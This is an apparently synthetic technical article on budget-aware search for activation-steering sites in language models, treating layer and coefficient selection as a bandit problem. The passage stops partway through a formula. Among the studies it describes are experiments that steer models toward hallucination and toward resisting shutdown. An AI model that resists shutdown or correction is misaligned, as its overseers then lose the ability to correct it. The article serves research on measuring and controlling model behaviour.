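# Budget-aware search for the places inside a language model where safety-relevant behaviour can be controlled

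## What an intervention site is and why it has to be searched for

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal activations. This can, for example, make the model flatter users less, invent fewer facts or accept correction more readily. The result depends heavily on the size of the addition and on the intervention site, which is the place in the network where the engineer adds the vector. A site that works for one behaviour in one model may do nothing for another, or may damage the model's output. Nobody can yet determine the right site from a model's design, so someone has to test candidate sites, and each test requires running the model and scoring its output.

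Budget-aware search means trying to find a good setting within a limited number of tests. The sites and vectors come from interpretability research, and the rules for allocating tests come from bandit theory, the branch of statistics about choosing among options of uncertain quality.

### How a steering vector enters the network

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Each of these parts computes something from the list and adds the result back, so the list after layer 15 is the token's original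 numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A post on the Alignment Forum, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, describes it as a linear space that all layers read from and add to. Heads and MLPs read by linear projection, which means each responds only to the stream's components along certain directions.

Layers pass information forward by adding vectors to a running sum, so a researcher can add a vector too, and every later layer will receive it combined with the model's own.

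The commonest recipe for the vector is difference-in-means, which starts from contrastive pairs: matched inputs that differ in whether they show the target behaviour. In a corrigibility pair used by Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a developer proposes to change the model's conversational style and asks whether it agrees. One version ends with the answer "Yes", the other with "No". The model processes both, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the answer token in each. With N pairs, the steering vector at a given layer is the average difference,

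v = (1/N) × sum of (positive activation − negative activation),

and steering replaces the stream h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the coefficient. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it.

A stream with only two numbers is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose three corrigibility pairs give these activations at some layer:

| Pair | Accepts correction | Resists correction | Difference |
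| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

The differences sum to (6, 3), so v = (2, 1). A new prompt produces the stream (1, 2). Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number, and the model accepts correction when this number exceeds 2. Without steering, the model resists. With α = 0.5 the stream becomes (2, 2.5), exactly on the boundary. With α = 1 it becomes (3, 3) and the model accepts. With α = 2 it becomes (5, 4) and the model still accepts, but the stream is almost three times its original length, and the later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training. In real models, the text degrades at this point. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B, Hundia and colleagues got a fluent, corrigible answer with a coefficient of 2 and the same sentence over and over with a coefficient of 10.

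The toy stream also shows two ways a layer can fail. If the layers above respond along the direction (1, −2) instead, adding (2, 1) contributes 1×2 − 2×1 = 0. The pairs differ as clearly as before, but the layers above don't use the direction in which they differ. At another layer, the three differences might be (2, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), which average to zero and leave no vector to add.

Coefficients do not carry over between layers either, because both the vector and the stream change length with depth. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. In the toy case with α = 1, both lengths are √5 and the ratio is 1.

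### Kinds of site, and how many there are

Adding a vector to the whole stream after one layer is the coarsest option. The number of possible sites grows quickly as they get finer. The counts below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of site | What the intervention changes | Candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | The residual stream after one layer | 32 |
| Attention head | The output of one head | 32 × 32 = 1,024 |
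| Neuron | One unit inside an MLP | More than 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 |
| Learned feature | One direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many | Usually more than 4,096 per layer |
| Token position | Any of the above, at chosen tokens only | Multiplies each count |

Combinations are worse: there are 523,776 ways to pick two heads to steer together.

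Token position matters both when the experimenter records activations to build the vector and when the experimenter applies the vector. Free-text answers have no single answer token to record. Hundia and colleagues compared three choices: the average over all response tokens, the last response token, and the last prompt token, which comes just before the model starts to write.

Even after the kind of site is chosen, the search is large because each configuration to be tested combines one site, one vector and one coefficient. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at 5 coefficients, which makes 110 configurations per behaviour and model, or 330 across their three ways of building the vector. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, allowed every layer and nine coefficients. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so this gives 720 configurations for a single way of building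 the vector. They scored each configuration they tried on 100 questions, so covering the whole grid would take 72,000 scored responses for one behaviour.

### The best layer moves with the behaviour and the model

A default layer that worked everywhere would remove most of this cost. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and coefficient for 20 behaviours in each of three models, with a utility that averages how strongly a response shows the behaviour and how coherent it is. These are some of the best configurations they found in the two larger models, with the coefficient in brackets:

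| Behaviour | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | layer 31 (1.5) | layer 32 (2.0) |
| Hallucination | layer 42 (3.0) | layer 29 (2.5) |
| Hedging | layer 33 (3.5) | layer 44 (2.5) |
| Moralizing | layer 31 (2.0) | layer 28 (3.0) |
| Professional tone | layer 49 (2.0) | layer 5 (1.0) |

In Gemma, the best layer for hallucination comes eleven layers after the one for sycophancy, but in Llama it comes three layers before. Even the order of the behaviours differs between the models, so a rule such as "hallucination sits late" that helps in Gemma would mislead in Llama. The oddest entry, layer 5 for professional tone, may be there because the model probably writes professionally anyway and a weak push at an early layer doesn't change that.

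The table lists the best configuration that a search found, which may not be the best that exists, and the way of building the vector varies from row to row, so a difference of one or two layers means nothing. In Gemma, 16 of the 20 behaviours have their best layer between 28 and 34, and eight of them share layer 30, so layer 30 would be a decent first guess there. In Llama, the best layers range from 24 to 45 even excluding professional tone. All of these searches steered toward the behaviour, but someone who wants less sycophancy will subtract the vector, and the best place to subtract it may be different.

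The main contrary evidence comes from Raj, who scored seven behaviours by multiple choice in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The selected layers fell in a narrow band in each model: 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. In Mistral, layer 13 was selected for six of the seven behaviours. One default layer per model is therefore nearly adequate for small models and one-token answers. The default has to be set for each model, because the Qwen band is much deeper than the others and a default carried over from Llama would miss it. It is unclear whether the wider spread in the larger models comes from their size, the free-text scoring or the more varied list of behaviours, because the two studies differ in all three.

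Changing the vector can also change the best layer. Raj found that sycophancy in Mistral was best steered at layer 13, while *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which derives its vector from a curvature analysis, puts the best layer at 19. The best layer can even differ between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a tiny model with two layers and four possible inputs. Two of the inputs respond best at the first layer and two at the second, and steering an input at the wrong layer pushes the behaviour in the wrong direction. This proves that such cases can exist but doesn't show how common they are. When the best layer does vary between inputs, a search for a single configuration finds the best compromise over a set of prompts.

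### Why a test at one layer can mislead

A weak steering result at a single layer has at least two possible explanations. The vector may capture the behaviour badly, or it may be a good vector applied at the wrong layer. Testing only one layer cannot distinguish between them. Robertson and colleagues argue that much of the reported unreliability of steering comes from this confusion, since earlier evaluations often used the same layer, or the same few layers, for all behaviours. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steering at early layers left performance near the unsteered level, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering.

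Corrigibility in Qwen3.5 9B is an example of how such a test goes wrong. Hundia and colleagues built steering vectors from the last response token and applied them at three late layers (all between 24 and 30), trying five coefficients at each. They tried these layers because a ranking score that takes little compute had put them first. The corrigibility score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.44 to 0.60. The full sweep found an earlier layer that gave 0.93. Anyone who had tested only the late layers would have concluded that this model's corrigibility is hard to control, no matter how carefully they tuned the steering strength.

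A full sweep over layers can mislead in the same way if the vector is poor. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of Hundia and colleagues' 110 configurations reached only 0.39 with last-token vectors, against 0.98 with vectors averaged over the whole response. (They steered toward hallucination, which measures control but is the opposite of what a safety engineer wants.)

A thorough search can fail because there was little to find, as *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper tested function vectors and task vectors, two related techniques that add or substitute activations to make a model perform a task, such as translation, without examples in the prompt. It searched every layer in up to 36 models, and for function vectors it also tried eight choices of how many attention heads to use and eight strengths. Several model families still showed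 no improvement or got worse. These results concern tasks rather than behaviours like sycophancy, so they do not transfer directly.

### The search as a bandit problem

Suppose a commuter has twenty mornings to try four bus routes before buying a yearly pass for one of them. The routes differ in average travel time, but traffic makes any single journey a poor guide. Instead of riding each route five times, the commuter might do better to drop a route that was very slow three times in a row and use the spare mornings on the two that look close.

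Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In steering, an arm is one configuration, and a pull is one steered response together with its score. An arm's quality is its true mean utility, the average it would score over all the prompts that matter. An arm's gap is the best arm's true mean minus its own. Scores vary from pull to pull even if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, because each pull draws a new prompt and some prompts are easier to steer on than others.

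The number of pulls needed to compare two configurations depends largely on the gap between their true means. For example, two configurations might have true means of 0.70 and 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in their individual scores. After 10 pulls of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.30 × √(2/10), or about 0.13. This is larger than the gap, and the worse configuration has the higher average about 23% of the time. After 100 pulls of each, that falls to about 1%. If the gap were 0.05, it would still be 12% after 100 pulls of each. For a given error rate, the number of pulls needed is proportional to (standard deviation / gap)², so halving the gap requires four times as many pulls.

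In the better-known version of the bandit problem, the goal is to collect as much reward as possible while learning which option is best. A commuter who must be at work every morning, with no pass to buy, cares about each late arrival, and should mostly ride whichever route looks best so far while checking the others now and then. The commuter with the pass to buy cares only about the final choice. This second problem, called best-arm identification, fits steering because only the chosen configuration is deployed, so a garbled response during the search harms no user. A method that maximizes reward along the way keeps returning to the current leader and can try the runner-up too rarely to establish which is better, whereas a method for best-arm identification tries both many times.

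Best-arm identification has two standard goals. The fixed-budget goal is to minimise the chance of naming the wrong arm after a given number of pulls. The fixed-confidence goal is to use as few pulls as possible while keeping the chance of error within a given limit. A method's sample complexity is the number of pulls it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

Published steering searches often count their budgets differently. In Robertson and colleagues' search, a trial is one configuration scored on all 100 questions, so their budget of 50 trials amounts to 5,000 pulls. Each configuration that reaches testing uses 100 pulls, whether it is hopeless or a close contender.

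## Defining success and pricing one trial

A steering search can look for the best configuration, any configuration that is good enough, or every configuration that is good enough, or it can establish that none is good enough. These goals need very different numbers of trials, so an engineer should choose among them before running anything. The engineer also has to decide how to score a response numerically, and to know how noisy the score is and how much compute it takes.

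### What the search should return

Finding the single best configuration takes many pulls when the top configurations perform almost equally well. This is often the case in steering, where Robertson and colleagues found that some behaviours respond well at many neighbouring layers and coefficients. If two configurations differ by 0.01, which no user would notice, and the standard deviation is still 0.30, picking the better one 95% of the time takes about 4,900 pulls of each.

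Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, proposed a goal that avoids this waste. They call an arm good if its true mean reaches a threshold, and the search reports an arm as soon as the evidence for it is strong enough. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, Δ the distance between the arm's mean and the threshold, and δ the permitted chance of error, confirming a good arm takes roughly

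(2σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

pulls. With σ = 0.30, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.60, this gives 24 pulls for an arm with a true mean of 0.75, and 216 for one at 0.65. A rival at 0.74 makes no difference, because only the distance to the threshold enters the formula. The formula is the leading term for very small δ. Real searches need more, partly because they must also guard against lucky scores among many arms.

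Listing every good configuration takes more pulls, since the search has to test each one enough to place it above or below the threshold. Showing that none is good takes as many. If 540 configurations all had a true mean of 0.45, ruling them out at 24 pulls each would take about 13,000 pulls. A smaller budget can support only the weaker claim that the search found no good configuration.

Even a complete verdict applies only to the vectors tested. Hundia and colleagues steered Qwen3.5 9B toward survival instinct (resisting shutdown). Vectors averaged over the response raised the score from 0.39 to 0.45 at the best layer, but the score reached 0.99 with vectors from the last prompt token.

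Most engineers will want to set thresholds for both behaviour and quality. *Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2025) scores each arm by its largest shortfall from any threshold. With thresholds of 0.60 for behaviour and 0.80 for coherence, an arm with means of 0.75 and 0.78 has shortfalls of −0.15 and 0.02. Its score is 0.02, and it fails because that is above zero. The number of pulls needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) covers the search for the best arm that passes every threshold within a fixed budget. It assumes that the measured attributes are independent, but the behaviour and coherence of a single response are not.

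A sensible threshold for success is what a plain instruction in the prompt achieves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared activation steering with prompting on two models and found no steering method that had a stronger effect on the target without also having more side effects overall. In Robertson and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 27B, the best of five prompts for sycophancy had a utility of 83.9 out of 100, and the best steering configuration had 84.8. For hallucination, the prompt scored higher, 92.1 to 91.3. Even the best steering configuration may therefore not be worth using.

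### Turning a response into a score

Both ratings in Robertson and colleagues' utility come from a judge, another language model, which scores each response from 0 to 100 for the behaviour (the concept score) and for coherence:

U = ½ × (concept score + coherence),

averaged again over the questions. They also tried a rating for relevance and dropped it, because relevance fell whenever coherence did and the extra judging didn't change the ranking.

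An average lets a gain in one rating offset an equal loss in the other. A fluent response with no trace of the behaviour gets 50, and so does gibberish that gets full marks for the behaviour. Judges can rate incoherent text highly for the behaviour. Hundia and colleagues' judge gave the looping reply from Gemma 2 9B +3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, and 0 for fluency.

The problem is worse for an engineer who wants less of a behaviour. A configuration that reduces the model's output to gibberish can appear to remove sycophancy, because gibberish contains no flattery. The scoring code can add to this problem. Hundia and colleagues' code records a 0 if it can't read a number from the judge's reply after three retries, and on their sycophancy scale 0 means honest. They steered toward sycophancy, so a failed reading counted against the configuration. For an engineer steering away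 from sycophancy, the same code would record a failed reading as a perfect result.

The main alternative is a quality floor: discard every configuration whose quality is too low, then take the one with the strongest behaviour. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented case, where behaviour means one minus the sycophancy rating and all scores run from 0 to 1:

| Configuration | Behaviour | Coherence | Average | Harmonic mean |
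| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The average selects A, which has almost no sycophancy left but often rambles. A coherence floor of 0.80 selects B, and a floor of 0.90 selects C. The harmonic mean also selects B, because it is lower than the average when the two scores are uneven. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) explains that AxBench, a widely used steering benchmark, takes the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, fluency and relevance, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For another dataset, the paper adjusts each method's coefficient until coherence is 80 out of 100 and compares the behaviour at that level.

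The choice of floor is partly arbitrary, and it can change which method wins. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared seven steering methods, keeping only coefficients at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both passed a floor, then moved that floor from 50 to 90. Changing the floor made hardly any difference below about 70, and at 95 nothing passed. On personality traits, the paper's own method led at a floor of 85, with a 29% improvement over the unsteered model, compared with 24% for the runner-up, Linear-AcT. At a floor of 90, the paper's method improved on the unsteered model by 17% and Linear-AcT by 25%. This reversal is partly due to averaging, because Linear-AcT had no passing coefficient for one of the five traits on one model, so its average left that trait out. On emotions, the same method won at every floor.

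Testing a configuration against a fluency floor is also subject to sampling error. Hundia and colleagues accept a configuration only if more than 28 of its 32 responses are at least passably fluent. A configuration that garbles one response in ten would pass this test about 60% of the time, and one that garbles one in five would pass 9% of the time. They report that most configurations had either very few garbled responses or a large majority, which would make the exact cut-off less important, though they did not test other cut-offs. No coefficient passed at some layers, including eight when they used last-token vectors to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward preferring immediate rewards.

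Raj limits the loss of the model's abilities instead of its fluency. For each coefficient, he measures the change in accuracy on three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science questions and common sense. A coefficient passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for every change is within the permitted loss. Raj then picks the passing coefficient with the strongest effect on behaviour. A coefficient of zero is always available, so the procedure can return the unsteered model. It did so in 32 of 56 cases when the permitted loss was 1 percentage point, in one case at 3 points, and in none at 5.

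Raj acknowledges that many of those 32 rejections may reflect caution more than damage. An intervention that changes whether the model is right on 8% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, does no net harm. It still fails, because the lower end of its interval is more than 1 point below zero. The floor also protects only the abilities it measures. At the 3-point setting, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj had left out of the floor. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear, because that test had only 64 questions.

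### Where the noise comes from

Two engineers who test the same configuration can get different averages because they used different prompts, because the model worded its answers differently, or because they used different judges. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two with a standard identity:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question.

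Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Data noise alone can hide a small difference. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

Robertson and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes prediction noise, so a repeated prompt produces the same response, and a deterministic judge gives that response the same score. A second pull on the same prompt therefore adds no information, and each configuration has at most 100 useful pulls, one for each of their prompts. After those pulls, the engineer knows the exact average score on the 100 prompts but is still uncertain about every other prompt.

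With random sampling, repeating a prompt adds some information, but usually less than a new prompt would, so it is better to use new prompts while any remain. Suppose data noise contributes 0.06 to the variance and prediction noise 0.03, which together give the standard deviation of 0.30 used above. The average over one response to each of 100 prompts then has a standard error of 0.03. Five responses to each of 20 prompts take the same compute but give a standard error of 0.057.

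Giving every configuration the same prompts makes comparisons more precise. A prompt that is hard to steer on tends to lower both configurations' scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.05, 100 pulls of each configuration on separate prompts led to the wrong choice 12% of the time. If the two configurations' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, using shared prompts reduces this to 3% with the same number of pulls. The engineer only has to shuffle the prompts once and go through them in the same order for every configuration.

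Wang measured a similar gain when comparing whole models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest difference that can be detected reliably is 11 percentage points with unpaired scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over repeated answers. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding figures for steering configurations. The same prompts are plausibly hard whichever of two layers in a model is steered, but experimenters should measure the correlation between the two layers' scores in a pilot run.

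### When judges disagree

Using more prompts reduces the noise from prompts and sampling, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently lenient or strict. Robertson and colleagues measured the effect of this bias by having three judges score the same 88,000 responses from Gemma 3 27B. The responses covered 20 behaviours, each with 39 steering configurations and one prompted baseline.

| Judge | Mean concept score |
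| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 40.1 |

A spread of 19 points is a serious problem for any goal with a fixed threshold, because a configuration that comfortably clears 50 with one judge may fail with another on the same responses. An engineer who sets a threshold should tie it to one named judge, or define it as a margin over the same judge's score for the unsteered model or for a prompt.

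The judges agreed much better on how the configurations ranked. Correlations between their mean concept scores across configurations ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. All three chose the same best configuration for 9 of the 20 behaviours, two of the three agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. For this check, Robertson and colleagues multiplied concept score by coherence instead of averaging them, so the counts might differ under their usual utility.

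They conclude that the choice of judge does not affect which behaviours look easy or hard to steer, and the data support that. But they do not report how much utility, as scored by one judge, is lost by using the configuration another judge prefers, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs one configuration. The 39 configurations also came from a coarse grid of every fifth layer and three coefficients. On a full grid, where neighbours are more alike, judges would probably disagree about the best configuration more often, but less utility would be lost when they did.

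Human ratings give some reassurance about judges in general. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 steered responses, and their ratings put the steering methods in the same order as the judge did. The differences between those methods were large, so the result does not show that a judge can rank two adjacent layers.

A quality rating may also depend on the behaviour itself. When Robertson and colleagues instructed Gemma to be sycophantic, without changing its activations, its mean coherence was 60, compared with 89 for hedging and 92 for a professional tone. Either the instruction made the model ramble or the judge rates flattery as incoherent. In the second case, reducing sycophancy would raise a configuration's coherence score as well as its behaviour score, so the same change would be counted twice.

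### What a trial costs

In Robertson and colleagues' experiments, generating 100 responses of at most 256 tokens took about 4 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) for the Gemma models, and judging them took another half minute. One trial therefore takes about 2.7 seconds. Generation accounts for eight ninths of that, so a faster judge would save little time. Llama 3.3 70B needed 5 minutes on two GPUs, so each trial used more than twice as much GPU time. Multiple-choice questions would take far less time because they need only one token of output.

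The project used about 4,000 GPU-hours for 20 behaviours and three models, including about 700 hours of exploration and development. The researchers reduced the total by storing the result of every configuration they tested so that later searches could reuse it. Collecting activations and building the vectors took about 50 hours, or less than an hour for each behaviour in each model.

The running example is invented but uses realistic numbers. An engineer wants to make a 60-layer model less sycophantic. Each layer has one steering vector, and there are nine coefficients to try, which gives 540 configurations. The engineer has 2,500 prompts and sets aside 500 to check the final choice, leaving 2,000 for the search. With greedy decoding, 2,000 is also the largest number of useful pulls for any one configuration.

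Each response receives a utility between 0 and 1. The utility is 0 if the response's coherence is below 0.70, and one minus its sycophancy rating otherwise. The quality floor therefore applies to each response, so garbled text counts as a failure and every pull still produces one number, as most bandit methods require. A low average can mean either weak steering or broken text, so the engineer also stores the coherence and sycophancy ratings separately. Individual utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.30.

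Scoring 100 responses from each of the 540 configurations would take 54,000 pulls, or 40.5 GPU-hours. The engineer has a fixed budget of 5,000 pulls, or 3.75 GPU-hours, the same as one of Robertson and colleagues' 50-trial searches. The goal is to find the best configuration within that budget.

Dividing the pulls equally would give each configuration nine, and an average of nine scores has a standard error of 0.10. With 540 such averages, the highest would typically be about 0.80 by luck alone, even if every configuration had a true mean of 0.50. The engineer needs either a reason to exclude most of the 540 before the first pull, or a way to drop the poor ones early and spend the remaining pulls on the rest.

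## Ranking layers from stored activations before any steering

To build steering vectors, the engineer has already run the model on contrastive pairs and stored its residual stream. Each run passes through every layer, so these runs provide activations and a steering vector for each of the 60 layers in the running example. Several research groups have tried to use the stored activations to rank layers before generating any steered responses. With almost no extra computation, a good ranking would give the search a short list of layers to start from.

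The groups disagree about what a promising layer looks like. Robertson and colleagues favour layers where the pairs' differences point in similar directions. Hundia and colleagues favour layers where the steering vector cleanly separates the two kinds of activation. *TopoSteer* favours layers where the pairs' differences are widely spread, which is nearly the opposite of Robertson and colleagues' criterion.

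None of these scores involves the coefficient, so each layer on the short list still has nine coefficients to test. Swapping the positive and negative examples also reverses the vector but leaves every score unchanged, so the scores can't show whether a layer is better for adding sycophancy or for removing it.

### Whether the pairs agree on a direction

Robertson and colleagues call their score prompt-boundary alignment. The prompt boundary is the last prompt token. At each layer they take the difference between the two activations of every pair, and then average the cosine over all possible couples of differences:

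alignment = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all i < j.

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The three corrigibility pairs used earlier to illustrate steering had differences of (2, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 3). The cosines between these differences are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, so the alignment, which is their mean, is 0.47.

A steering vector is an average of the differences between paired activations, and it represents them well only if they are similar. If the differences all point the same way, adding the average moves every input in roughly the direction of its own pair's difference. If they point in many directions, they largely cancel, and the average may match none of them.

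For each of 20 behaviours, Robertson and colleagues had GPT-5 write five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Each combination of pair and question gives one activation difference, so each layer has 500 differences per behaviour. They steered with a vector averaged over the response tokens, because it worked better, but measured alignment at the prompt boundary. Alignment measured on the response tokens failed to identify the most effective layers in the vast majority of cases.

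They then searched for the best layer and coefficient in three models, once over all layers and once over only the 15 with the highest alignment. Both searches used the same optimiser, which picks each trial based on earlier results. Restricting the layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility a run eventually found from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction of 39.8%. This shortened each search on the Gemma models by roughly 25 minutes. The best utility found changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average, though it fell noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of behaviour and model.

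The benefit was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, where the restriction shrinks the search from 720 configurations to 135. The number of trials for that model fell by 42.7%, and its best utility rose by 0.8 points. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers, so a list of 15 excludes fewer than half of them.

The saving is real but hard to use directly, because an engineer doesn't know a search's best result until it ends and so can't stop on reaching 95% of it. The number of trials also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.0 even after the restriction.

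The test shows that alignment beats having no prior, but not that it beats a sensible default for the model. It compared alignment with a search over every layer, including the earliest and latest, which seldom work. In Gemma 3 27B, layers 23 to 37 include the best layer found for 17 of the 20 behaviours. Searching only those layers for every behaviour would presumably have saved many trials too, although someone would have to know which layers to choose.

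### How well the vector separates the two groups

Hundia and colleagues use the discriminability index, d′, which Joschka Braun and colleagues had earlier used to predict whether a behaviour could be steered at all. It measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering vector, relative to the scatter within each group. The calculation projects each stored activation a onto the vector v:

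κ = 2 × (a − μ)·v / |v|²,

where μ is the midpoint between the two group averages. This puts the average positive activation at +1 and the average negative one at −1. Then

d′ = |mean of κ⁺ − mean of κ⁻| / √(½ (variance of κ⁺ + variance of κ⁻)).

In the corrigibility example, the three accepting activations have κ values of 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6, and the three resisting activations have values of −1.4, −0.2 and −1.4. The means are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 0.32, so d′ is 2/√0.32, or about 3.5. If both groups followed a bell curve, a cut halfway between the means would misclassify about 4% of activations. If d′ were half as large, the cut would misclassify about 19%.

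The test covered five behaviours (sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct and a preference for immediate rewards) in three models. Where the full sweep took 110 steered runs, using only the layer with the highest d′ took 5, one for each coefficient. Using the top three layers took 15, after which a validation set decided which of the three to keep. Hundia and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible gain that the short list recovered:

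(selected score − unsteered score) / (best score in the full sweep − unsteered score).

These are the medians over behaviours and models:

| Task, and tokens used to build the vector | Top layer only | Best of top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last response token | 33% | 90% |

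For corrigibility, vectors averaged over the response did especially well. The top three layers matched the full sweep in all three models, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. The last row includes the failure described earlier for corrigibility in Qwen3.5 9B, where d′ had ranked the three late layers highest.

Some results fell well below the medians. In the multiple-choice test for hallucination, the top three layers raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.32 to 0.76, while the best layer reached 0.96, so the short list recovered 69% of the gain. With last-prompt-token vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, the short list recovered 46%. For sycophancy in the same Llama model, the multiple-choice score fell from 0.86 to 0.82, though the full sweep gained only 0.02. Small differences mean little because each multiple-choice test had 50 questions and each free-text test had 32. An accuracy of 0.80 on 50 questions has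 a standard error of 0.06.

Hundia and colleagues did not compare their strategies with a random choice of layers. If half of the 22 layers steered nearly as well as the best, three layers chosen at random would usually include a good one, and a high median would be little evidence that d′ helps find good layers. In their plots for Gemma 2 9B, however, accuracy and d′ rise and fall together across layers for most behaviours, which is some evidence that d′ is useful for choosing layers.

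They also tested whether the projection could replace the judge. After steering, they fed the model's output back through the unsteered model, computed κ for it, and checked whether a positive κ meant that the output showed the behaviour. In multiple choice, this worked almost perfectly for corrigibility, hallucination and immediate rewards, where the highest d′ was between about 5 and 10. The sign of κ was close to useless for sycophancy and survival instinct, where the highest d′ was between 1.7 and 2.5. On free text, the results were inconsistent for every kind of vector, so an engineer still needs a judge.

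### Two layers that the scores rank oppositely

*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) chooses several layers to steer at once. Testing every combination is impractical, since a model with 32 layers has 4,960 ways to choose three. The method instead ranks layers by the sum of two terms, discriminability and consistency, and steers at the highest-ranked ones.

Discriminability, D, is the share of the total variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the groups:

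D = B / (B + W),

where B is the squared variation between the group averages and W the squared variation within the groups. Consistency, C, is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference.

LayerNavigator roughly combines what Robertson and colleagues measure with what Hundia and colleagues measure, because its two terms are closely related to their scores. If all the scores use the same activations and both groups are the same size, then D = d′² / (d′² + 4), so D and d′ rank layers identically. Sun and colleagues first rescale every coordinate to the same variance, however, which can change the ranking. Consistency is nearly the square root of alignment when there are many pairs, provided that each difference has the same length before averaging and both scores use the same token.

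*TopoSteer* instead treats each pair's difference as a point in space and joins all the points into one network, using straight lines with the smallest possible total length. This network is called a minimum spanning tree, and its total length is the layer's score. A longer tree means the differences are more widely spread, and the method steers at the layers with the longest trees.

Two layers with only three pairs each are enough to show the disagreement. Layer X repeats the corrigibility example. At layer Y, every activation lies twice as far from its group's average, in the same direction as before:

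| Pair | X: accepts | X: resists | X: difference | Y: accepts | Y: resists | Y: difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | (5, 2) | (1, 5) | (4, −3) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, −1) | (0, 5) |

The group averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1) at both layers, so both have the same steering vector, (2, 1). The scores are:

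| Score | Layer X | Layer Y | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 0.47 | 0.10 | X |
| d′ | 3.5 | 1.8 | X |
| Discriminability, D | 0.76 | 0.44 | X |
| D + C | 1.56 | 1.07 | X |
| Tree length | 4.5 | 8.9 | Y |

At layer X, the differences for pairs 2 and 3 are each √5, or about 2.24, from the difference for pair 1. The tree is made of the two lines connecting them to pair 1's difference, and its total length is about 4.5. At layer Y, both lines are twice as long.

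*TopoSteer* contains a theorem that generalises this example. Write each activation as its group's average plus an individual deviation, and multiply all the deviations by a number σ. Each pair's difference then consists of a part that all pairs share, which stays fixed, and an individual part, which grows with σ. The shared part shifts every point equally, which changes no distance between points. The individual part multiplies every distance by σ. The tree length is therefore σ times its original value, and always rises with σ. Discriminability becomes

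D(σ) = B / (B + σ²W),

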